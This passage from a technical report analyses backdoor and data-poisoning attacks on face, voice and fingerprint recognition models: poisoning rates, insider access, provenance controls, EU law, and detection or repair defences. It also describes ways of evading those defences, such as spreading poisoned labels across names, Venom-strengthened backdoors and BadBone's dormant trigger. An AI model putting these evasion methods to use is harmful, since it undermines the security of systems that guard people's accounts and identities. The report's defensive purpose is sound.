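|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set, sunglasses | 57 of about 600,000 | 0.0095% | about 31,000 |
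| Open-set, usual rate | 290,000 of 5.8 million | 5% | 59 |
| Open-set, lowest rate that worked | 2,900 of 5.8 million | 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| Open-set, rate that failed | 580 of 5.8 million | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

At two seconds per picture, checking a sample of 6,000 takes a little over three hours, while checking the whole collection would take about 3,200 hours. Visible triggers in open-set training data are large enough that a reviewer has some chance of finding them, though the reviewer may see an altered picture without recognising that it was altered.

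Some insiders can also alter large numbers of pictures more easily than others. A labeller who works by hand would have to alter thousands of pictures without attracting attention, while an engineer who prepares the data with a program could alter them all in one step.

Smaller data sets may be easier to poison. If an operator fine-tunes a public extractor on 100,000 of its own pictures, a poisoning rate of 0.05% means altering only 50 of them. This is similar to the method of Le Roux and colleagues, who also planted their backdoors by training an existing model further. However, they did not try such a small set, and it is unclear whether an extractor could learn a trigger from 50 pictures as well as from 2,900.

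The two voice attacks designed to open any account altered larger shares of the data, and fingerprints have no known minimum.

None of these figures limits someone who can edit the weights, because weight surgery alters no training examples.

### Passing for a mistake or for fine-tuning

Large collections contain mistakes, so a wrong label is not suspicious in itself. MS1MV2, for example, is a semi-automatically refined version of MS-Celeb-1M, an older collection that needed cleaning.

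Wrong labels are easier to detect when thousands of them name the same person. MS1MV2 has about 68 pictures per person on average. If an attacker relabels 2,900 pictures as "Erik", that name will have more than 40 times the average, and anyone who counts the pictures under each name will notice. Chen and colleagues' 57 pictures would have been much less conspicuous, since the people in their collection had about 470 pictures each.

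For this reason, the main recommendation of Le Roux and colleagues for feature extractors is that developers use large data sets with many people and limit the number of pictures per person. With a limit of 500 in a collection the size of MS1MV2, no single name could account for more than 0.0086% of the pictures, which is below the rate at which the attack failed. Setting the limit takes little effort and does not require anyone to recognise a trigger.

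Le Roux and colleagues' recommendation may not stop an attacker who spreads the altered pictures over many names. When they shuffled the names of pictures with the trigger, all five of their extractors still learned an all-to-one backdoor, with success rates between 95.5% and 100%, although one extractor failed to learn ordinary faces when the trigger was the patch. It is unclear how serious this gap is, because they used a poisoning rate of 5% and one of those backdoors almost disappeared in a complete system. They do not discuss what this result means for their recommendation.

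Clean-label poisoning avoids suspicious counts. If the 30% rate in those experiments refers to one person's pictures, the attacker would alter about 20 pictures of an average person in MS1MV2, all under the correct name. That would be discreet enough for an insider, but the patch hardly worked at that rate. Zelenkova and colleagues consider an attack with correct labels in which the trigger is also invisible to the human eye, so a reviewer who looked at every picture would still miss it. The attack targets closed-set models, where an insider could more plausibly use it.

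The claim that attackers resemble honest developers is most convincing for finished models. Zehavi and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, edits its last layer and uploads the result as a version fine-tuned to perform better on some task. Honest developers do the same thing, but without adding a backdoor. Because the publisher openly describes the model as fine-tuned, a customer who notices the changed last layer learns nothing new. Zehavi and colleagues add that users may wrongly believe such a limited edit could not hide a backdoor.

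### Signs that could prompt an inquiry

Some backdoors leave almost no trace when they are used. If a camera fails to match Gina with her picture on a watchlist, it raises no alarm for anyone to investigate. If the attacker has merged a traveller's face with Ana's and the traveller uses Ana's passport, the gate records a normal match. Even if Ana later proves that she was elsewhere, an investigator may blame ordinary error, because every biometric system accepts some impostors.

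An all-to-one backdoor is much easier to notice. Every stranger who uses it gets in under the accomplice's name, so the log may show the same employee entering two buildings at once. If the system keeps the pictures taken at each login, they will show different people holding up the same sticky note. An investigator who discovers this would know to question the accomplice first, because the logins are all under that person's name.

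The victim may also notice. A customer whose money disappears will complain even if the model's measured accuracy is high, and so will someone whose own pictures no longer match because of the attack.

A complaint leads to the discovery of the backdoor only if someone suspects the model. NIST describes "poison forensics", a method that traces an attack back to the malicious training examples, but it can begin only after someone has detected the attack.

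### Controls and their gaps

No single control covers all six positions. Data provenance means keeping a record of where each example came from and who has changed it since. NIST recommends such records for training data, along with access controls and checks that the data has not changed. These measures can reveal a file that someone swapped without permission and help to identify the source of a bad batch. They do not help if the supplier poisoned the pictures before recording them, or if an authorised labeller entered false labels. A cryptographic hash of the files can reveal only changes made after the hash was recorded, so it does not detect earlier poisoning.

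Public collections have often passed through several groups before a developer downloads them. The ArcFace developers made MS1MV2 by refining MS-Celeb-1M, and Le Roux and colleagues used the version that the face.EvoLVe software library provides. A developer who verifies the download knows only that it matches the library's copy.

Under two-person review, a second employee has to approve each batch of data, each change to the training program and each new model. An attacker then needs a reviewer who is dishonest or careless. Review should work best for code. Le Roux and colleagues, for example, attempted universal impersonation by adding a single term to the loss, and a competent reviewer would ask what that term was for. Images are harder to review because there are so many of them, and a person cannot interpret a matrix of weights by reading it.

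A digital signature on a model file shows who approved the file and that it has not changed since. If the recognition system loads only signed files, an intruder or technician cannot easily replace the deployed weights. Like a hash check, a signature does not detect backdoors inserted before signing or changes made to the model in memory. It also does not protect against a dishonest person who holds the signing key.

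Repeatable training can catch some tampering that signatures miss. A second team retrains the model with the same data, program, settings and random numbers, then compares the result with the delivered file. If the two are identical, the contractor used the same program as the second team, and nobody edited the weights after training. This check would not detect poisoned data, because the second run would learn the same backdoor.

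An exact match is also hard to achieve. NIST points out that randomness in machine learning makes a training process harder to verify. Two honest runs can differ, so a small malicious edit could pass for an ordinary difference. An attacker can also exploit the randomness itself. The Dropout Attack, which NIST mentions, manipulates random choices during training to make a model perform worse on selected classes. The second team should therefore choose the random numbers itself. An operator who has downloaded a public model may be unable to do any of this, because the publisher may not have released the training data. NIST calls designing models that can withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

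Supervised enrolment is meant to stop the accomplice. An employee who watches people enrol can ask them to take off sunglasses or put down a sticky note. This would stop all-to-one attacks with a visible trigger, as well as the patterned mask that needs no backdoor. In the survey by Chen, Shen and colleagues, users reported that such supervision was rare. An employee cannot recognise a trigger that is a person's natural face, and might not notice a click in the background of a voice recording. A dishonest enrolment officer could also let the accomplice through.

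A second factor, such as a card or a registered phone, limits what an attacker gains from a false match. Someone whose face the system accepts as Ana's still needs Ana's phone. This is probably the best protection for a bank customer because it works regardless of who planted the backdoor or how. It is much weaker against an all-to-one attack, since the accomplice can lend out both the identity and the card. It does not help with watchlists, because the people on them do not log in and so cannot be asked for a card.

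Le Roux and colleagues say less about the other parts of a face recognition system. For face detectors, they refer to the recommendations of earlier research. For liveness detectors, they suggest defences already demonstrated on face recognition tasks. They also propose a training method that removes people whose pictures the extractor learns suspiciously fast, though this is a technical defence and does not restrict access.

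### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems, explicitly mentions poisoning (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, the systems' security measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that manipulate the training data or the pretrained components used in training. The article does not prescribe particular controls, so a provider could choose signatures, review or something else.

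Its wording fits insiders poorly, because it requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. A labeller on the provider's payroll is authorised to change labels and is not obviously a third party. But the text can also be read to cover the labeller, since nobody authorised them to enter false labels and the sentence about poisoned data does not mention third parties.

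A bigger limitation is that many biometric systems are not high-risk under the Act's biometrics category. That category includes remote biometric identification, but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, as the extract in Statewatch's *Annex I* shows. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives examples:

| High-risk as remote identification | Not high-risk as remote identification |
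|---|---|
| Searching stadium camera footage for offenders | Unlocking a phone |
| Comparing recorded voices with a database of known speakers | Logging in to a bank account |
| Identifying a burglary suspect from a private camera | Entering a secure area of an office or power facility |
| Searching media archives for selected people | Checking a driver's fingerprint against an identity card |

The deciding factor is whether people actively take part. Even a camera used to spot banned visitors at a stadium entrance is outside the category if visitors have to step in front of it.

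This boundary fits backdoor threats poorly. Scattering, which hides a person from a search of camera footage, affects systems that Article 15 will cover. All-to-one and universal impersonation backdoors mainly threaten systems that control logins and doors, which the biometrics category leaves out. Security duties may still apply to those systems under another part of the Act or under other laws.

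The duties do not apply yet, even to covered systems. They were originally due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, from 2 December 2027. The amendment also clarifies a separate grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so some systems may have longer.

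### Evidence from deployed systems

The known backdoor attacks on biometric systems are experiments. Neither NIST's examples of real poisoning attacks nor the research on faces, voices and fingerprints discussed so far includes a confirmed backdoor in a deployed system.

NIST's examples come from outside biometrics. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to train Gmail's spam filter to accept malicious messages. In another case, someone submitted many similar samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which caused VirusTotal to misclassify that family.

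None of these attacks needed an insider, because all three systems kept learning after release from material that the public could submit. A face or voice extractor normally does not learn from its users once it is in operation. The closest equivalent in biometrics is a template that updates itself after each login. These cases show that people poison real systems when it is easy, but they are weak evidence about whether insiders plant backdoors in recognition models.

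The lack of known cases is difficult to interpret, because if backdoors leave few signs, few would be found even if they were fairly common. But that reasoning could explain any absence of evidence, so it doesn't support the claim that the threat is real. All-to-one backdoors should leave signs in the logs, so the lack of known cases of that kind is slightly more informative.

Insiders may also have little reason to use a backdoor. An employee who manages a company's access system can probably add a false template to the database or issue an extra card, and neither requires any knowledge of neural networks. A backdoor, however, leaves no false entry in the database, keeps working after users enrol again, and can affect every customer who installs the same model. These advantages matter most to someone at a supplier, who can reach the model but not the customer's database.

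## Why testing often misses a backdoor, and what detection and repair achieve

An operator who buys a recognition model normally tests its accuracy before using it. This test can catch a poorly made backdoor, but a well-made one hardly changes the errors the test measures. Other methods search for the backdoor itself or try to remove it, and most were designed for models that choose from a fixed list of names.

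### What accuracy tests measure

An accuracy test runs ordinary samples through a system and counts the false acceptances and false rejections. A well-made backdoor affects only samples that contain the trigger or come from the target person, so a larger test does not help unless it happens to include such samples.

Suppose a test covers 10,000 people with 20 genuine comparisons each, and someone has edited the model so that it never recognises one particular person. If that person is in the test, the edit causes up to 20 extra failures in 200,000 comparisons, which raises the false rejection rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Training the same model twice could easily produce a larger difference. If the person is not in the test, it is unlikely to show anything.

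Le Roux and colleagues tested their extractors with the curve NIST recommends, which plots false rejections against false acceptances as the match threshold changes. For all five extractor designs, backdoored models that had properly learned ordinary faces produced much the same curves as clean ones. The curve is calculated only from comparison scores, so it contains no direct information about the training data or the weights.

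Accuracy tests do catch some backdoors. For example, the Whisper model that Krčo and colleagues altered made about twice as many transcription errors as the original. But a tester can notice such a change only by comparing the model with a clean version, which a buyer often doesn't have.

### What certification adds

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for passwordless login, certifies biometric products through independent laboratories. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), version 5.0 of the alliance's face verification requirements follows NIST's identity guidelines more closely. It also requires more subjects for some tests and sets stricter limits on false acceptances and false rejections.

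These changes make the accuracy figures more reliable, but none of them concerns training data or weights. Even a much larger group of test subjects would be unlikely to include the person a backdoor targets. If a laboratory tests 1,000 people from a country of 50 million, any particular resident has a one in 50,000 chance of being among them.

A stricter limit on false acceptances usually requires a higher match threshold. This should make it harder to use weight surgery, which edits a model's weights directly, to make two people match as one, but easier to use it to stop one person's samples from matching each other.

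### What each kind of defence assumes

Defences against backdoors fall into four broad families, each of which relies on an assumption about how backdoors behave:

| Defence | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Finding outliers in the training data | The network represents poisoned samples differently from ordinary ones | The attacker makes them look alike, or edits the weights without poisoning any data |
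| Reconstructing the trigger | Adding a small pattern to any input produces the attacker's result | The trigger is a person's natural face or voice |
| Filtering inputs at use | A sample with a trigger looks, sounds or behaves unusually | The trigger is an ordinary object, or there is no added trigger |
| Pruning or retraining the model | The backdoor uses different parts of the network from ordinary recognition | The attacker makes both use the same parts |

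To find outliers, a defender passes the training pictures through the network and compares the values its inner layers produce. If hundreds of pictures of strangers with a coloured square carry the label "Erik", they may form a separate group from the pictures of the real Erik. The defender then deletes the smaller group and retrains the model.

In *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested four such methods on small everyday images. Against a trigger blended over the whole picture, two methods removed 63% and 86% of the poisoned images, and the other two removed none. Against a version designed to keep the poisoned images from forming a separate group, no method removed more than 1.3%.

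Even removing 86% of the poisoned pictures may not be enough. The first attack had a poisoning rate of 10%, so the best method would leave a rate of about 1.5%. The face extractor that Le Roux and colleagues tested at low rates still learned its backdoor at 0.05%. The two experiments used different data and networks, but the large gap between 1.5% and 0.05% suggests that a defence has to remove nearly every poisoned picture.

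### Reconstructing a trigger

In a closed-set model, a defender can search for a trigger without having seen one. For each name, a program looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the model give that name to everybody. If most names require large changes but "Erik" needs only a small square, the square is probably a trigger. Neural Cleanse, one of the best-known defences, works this way.

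Real triggers may be sunglasses or hats, which such a search seldom reproduces exactly. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, therefore added a second step. They first look for a rough pattern v that minimises

average over x of [loss(f(x + v), t) + λ₁ · edges(v) + λ₂ · size(v)]

Here x is a clean picture, f is the network and t is the suspected name. The first term is small when the network outputs t, and the other two are smaller for patterns with few edges and small total changes. The program then compares the rough pattern with pictures of real accessories, places each accessory where it fits best, and measures how often that accessory makes the network output t.

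Raj and colleagues trained 50 backdoored networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger. Their search used 200 clean pictures and a list of 50 accessories similar but not identical to the triggers. In 74% of the networks, an accessory of the right kind and colour was among the top five results, compared with 56% for a program that tried every accessory in many positions. After they added 101 unrelated objects to the list, the figures fell to 68% and 38%.

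The search often found an accessory that worked even when it was not the original trigger. In 92% of the networks, the accessory it chose fooled the network more than 80% of the time. For backdoors that required two accessories at once, the search ranked the right answer in its top five in only 20% of cases, but the simpler program never found it.

These results assume that the defender already knows the network has a backdoor and which name it targets. Determining whether a network has a backdoor proved much harder. Raj and colleagues report that, in a test with ten clean and ten poisoned networks, the method detected 94% of the poisoned ones but also flagged half of the clean ones. If one in 100 models on the market had a backdoor, this method would raise about 50 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

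Raj and colleagues interpret the false alarms as "inadvertent backdoors", since some accessory did fool those networks. In this report's terms, they are adversarial examples, because nobody planted the weakness. An operator may still want to know about them, but they are not evidence of tampering.

### Why reconstruction does not fit face extractors

The search needs a list of names, and an open-set extractor has none. A developer who kept the temporary final layer from training could test the training names one by one. At one minute per name, this would take 59 days for the 85,000 people in MS1MV2, the dataset that Le Roux and colleagues used. A customer who receives only the extractor cannot run this search.

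A defender could instead look for a pattern that makes strangers resemble one another, by maximising

average over i ≠ j of cos(f(xᵢ + v), f(xⱼ + v))

where f now gives an embedding and xᵢ and xⱼ show different people. This matches the effect of an all-to-one backdoor, but clean extractors have such patterns too. The patterned mask described earlier made a clean MobileFaceNet match different people in 97% of cases, so this search might raise an alarm for every extractor. Restricting it to small patterns might help, because a small random patch produced matches in only 2.9% of cases on the same extractor. However, a pattern optimised for that small area could well do better than a random one.

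Neither search is suited to detecting weight surgery. When an attacker scatters Gina's pictures, no pattern added to other people's faces reproduces the effect, because the trigger is Gina's own face. Her pictures also do not move towards a common target. An inspector would need methods that look for the edit itself, such as checking the rank of the last matrix or comparing the outputs of two layers.

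Le Roux and colleagues discuss model pairing, an existing defence that does not have to reconstruct anything. It comes from a study by Unnervik and others, runs several models side by side, and was shown to protect extractors against a backdoor that makes one chosen person match another. Le Roux and colleagues expect it to work against all-to-one backdoors too, but did not test this. It needs at least one model known to be clean, and running several models takes more computation.

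### Asking other AI models to inspect the pictures

*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) looked for triggers using general AI models that can describe images. The researchers showed each picture to five commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and asked about stickers, unnatural make-up, inserted glasses and other suspicious details. The system flagged a picture if at least three models found something.

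They tested 100 pictures from each of three collections, two of faces and one of everyday objects. The vote caught every poisoned picture:

| Collection | Poisoned pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 |
| LFW (faces) | 17 of 17 | 1 of 83 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 of 10 | 2 of 90 |

The vote was much more reliable than some of the individual models. Claude Sonnet 4 missed three of the ten poisoned PubFig pictures and all ten poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 39% of the clean PubFig pictures.

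With samples this small, a detector that missed a quarter of all poisoned pictures would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. False alarms would also be a serious burden in a large collection. Checking MS1MV2 would take 29 million queries to commercial services, and at the rates for the two sets of faces, the vote would flag between 70,000 and 320,000 clean pictures. At the lowest poisoning rate that worked for Le Roux and colleagues, the collection would contain only 2,900 altered pictures.

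Wahida and colleagues try to repair the flagged pictures instead of deleting them. A program changes the pixels step by step until a classifier trained only on clean pictures gives the right name. They report a 100% success rate, and clean pictures treated the same way kept their correct names.

The 100% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program is given the right name and adjusts the picture towards it. In both face collections, it is also allowed to change a pixel by more than half the full brightness range. Attackers use the same technique to create adversarial examples, and with so much freedom it can make many networks output almost any name. The figure also measures only the clean classifier's answers, not whether a network trained on the repaired pictures would be free of the backdoor.

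Wahida and colleagues also propose the repair at login, where it makes even less sense because the system does not know who is in front of the camera. If the system used the name the person claims, the repair would push an impostor's picture towards the victim's identity. A defender with a trustworthy classifier trained on clean data could also use that classifier instead of the suspect one.

### Listening for one kind of voice trigger

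*Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for one known voice trigger. The attacker raises the pitch of a recording and hides a short high-pitched signal in it. The filter combines three measurements into a score: the speaker's pitch, the energy around the hidden signal's frequency, and the overall energy at high frequencies. A neural network then examines the recordings, and a vote over each person's recordings decides whether the account is suspicious.

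They used 2,218 accounts from LibriSpeech, 988 from VoxCeleb and a merged set, with ten three-second recordings per account. In each set, 5% of the accounts contained the trigger. In another 5%, the attacker had replaced half the recordings with other speech, which is data poisoning without a trigger. These are the results:

| Data | Attack success rate left | Triggered accounts among those flagged as triggered | Accounts with replaced recordings found |
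|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 4.2% | 81% | 95% |
| VoxCeleb | 11.1% | 71% | 94% |
| Merged | 15.2% | 73% | 93% |

Mohammadi and colleagues compare the first column with a success rate of 95% to 100% without a defence. That rate comes from the earlier paper that introduced the trigger, which used short spoken commands, so the comparison doesn't show the same system before and after the defence. Their "attack success rate" also appears to be the share of triggered accounts that escape detection, not the share that let an impostor in.

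The percentages probably rest on very few accounts. Triggering 5% of the test accounts would give about 27 triggered accounts in LibriSpeech and ten in VoxCeleb. A rate of 4.17% matches one miss in 24, and 11.11% matches one in nine.

The filter's main limit is that it looks for a particular sound. It has no obvious way to catch the pen clicks used by Fortier and colleagues, a sad tone of voice, or a backdoor that responds to someone's natural speech. An operator who does not know the trigger would need a different filter for each possibility. The filter is still useful against the trigger it was built for, since it takes only four to six seconds per account and works without retraining the voice model.

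### Removing the fastest learners

Le Roux and colleagues propose a defence called Early Identity Pruning, which exploits extractors' tendency to learn a simple trigger sooner than ordinary faces. During training, a program records how often the extractor assigns each person's pictures to the right name. Every 500 batches, it removes the person with the best score from the training data and resets the count, until it has removed ten people.

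If an attacker has put the trigger on pictures labelled "Erik", that name should soon have one of the best scores. In tests on five extractor designs, the defence removed the poisoned name early, and the backdoor's success rate was zero after batch 3,000. The defence makes all ten removals within 5,000 batches, less than one pass through MS1MV2. The protected extractors performed about as well on ordinary faces as normally trained ones.

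This is the most relevant result for current face systems, because it protects open-set extractors and does not require knowing the trigger. The developer has to give up at most ten of the roughly 85,000 people in the dataset. Le Roux and colleagues present it as a first experiment, and an attacker could still adapt to it in several ways.

An attacker who spread the trigger over more than ten names could leave some of them in the data. Shuffled names, which also produced all-to-one backdoors, might not give any single name an unusually good score. The defence may also work less well when a developer trains an existing extractor further, because the extractor already recognises most people and the poisoned name stands out less. The person running the training has to apply the defence, so it cannot protect against a dishonest contractor, and it cannot repair a finished model.

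### Repairing a finished model

A buyer who suspects that a finished model has a backdoor can prune it, which means removing the parts that seem to serve the backdoor, usually those that stay inactive on ordinary pictures. The buyer can also train the model further on clean data in the hope that it stops responding to the trigger. Krčo and colleagues showed in voice experiments that the same treatment can remove a backdoor from one model and leave much of it in another.

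Zhao and colleagues developed Venom, a training method that makes backdoors harder to remove. The attacker first trains a clean model and finds ten units in a late layer that are important for recognising the target category. A second term in the loss trains the backdoored model so that these units respond to pictures with the trigger much as they do to real pictures of the target. Removing the backdoor therefore risks damaging ordinary recognition.

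They tested eight attacks against eight repair methods. These are some of the success rates for a simple patch trigger on CIFAR-10:

| Repair | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor strengthened with Venom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Further training on clean images | 5.9% | 71.8% |
| Pruning and further training | 32.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconstructing the trigger and unlearning it | 14.2% | 67.7% |
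| Pruning parts that react too strongly to small changes | 34.0% | 3.0% |

The last repair removed the strengthened backdoor but cut the model's accuracy on ordinary images from 90% to 73%, so a buyer would probably reject the repaired model. Across all eight attacks and eight repairs on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate after repair was 42% for ordinary backdoors and 71% for strengthened ones.

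Venom requires control of training, so a dishonest contractor or model publisher could use it, but someone who can only alter data could not. The main experiments used everyday objects and traffic signs with fixed categories. It is uncertain how well the method would protect an all-to-one backdoor in an open-set extractor, where the trigger does not have to lead to any real person's pictures.

### A backdoor that is inactive during inspection

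Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, another way to defeat inspection. The attacker publishes a large general image model with a backdoor that works only when the trigger is present and the customer has already adapted the model to a new task through prompt learning, a customisation method that takes little compute.

In one test, the trigger succeeded in 0.10% of cases before adaptation, the same rate as for a clean model, and in close to 99% afterwards. An inspector who tests the downloaded model would therefore find no sign of the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

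The researchers tried six published defences. The scanners Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all six poisoned models as clean. A third, MNTD, usually detected the backdoor in one larger type of model but missed it in most of the others. One repair method suppressed the backdoor but left the model too inaccurate to rely on, and another failed to remove it. Help Net Security does not give a separate result for the sixth defence.

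BadBone was tested on general image models, not on face, voice or fingerprint recognition. The attack also requires the attacker to anticipate the customer's task, and the customer to use prompt learning and follow the publisher's advice on matching the model's categories to new ones. Face extractors compare embeddings and do not need such categories, so the attack would have to change considerably. Still, BadBone is a good reason to repeat security tests after adapting any model.

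### What the undetectability theorem proves

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that there are backdoors no practical test can detect. They constructed such backdoors in two ways, under different assumptions.

The first method works for any classifier. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A slight change to an input can embed a valid signature, and the model then gives the answer the attacker chose. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot feasibly find any input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. This guarantee doesn't cover someone who can examine the model's internal structure, where the added check might be visible.

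The second construction stays hidden even from an inspector with all the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain simple networks, whose trainer picks some weights at random and learns the rest. The attacker draws the random weights from a rigged distribution. Telling this distribution apart from an honest one would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is infeasible for any computer.

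Neither proof shows that every backdoor is undetectable. Several of the methods above can find the patches and edited matrices used in the face experiments, which do not rely on these constructions. Face extractors learn all their layers, so the second proof does not directly apply to them. The signature in the first construction depends on precise values in the digital input, which a camera would probably not preserve. This backdoor would be more practical for an attacker who can feed images directly into the system.

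The proofs also concern detection, so they do not rule out removing a backdoor without finding it. But the first one limits certification, because a laboratory that can only run a supplier's model and look at its answers cannot prove with any feasible number of tests that the model has no backdoor.
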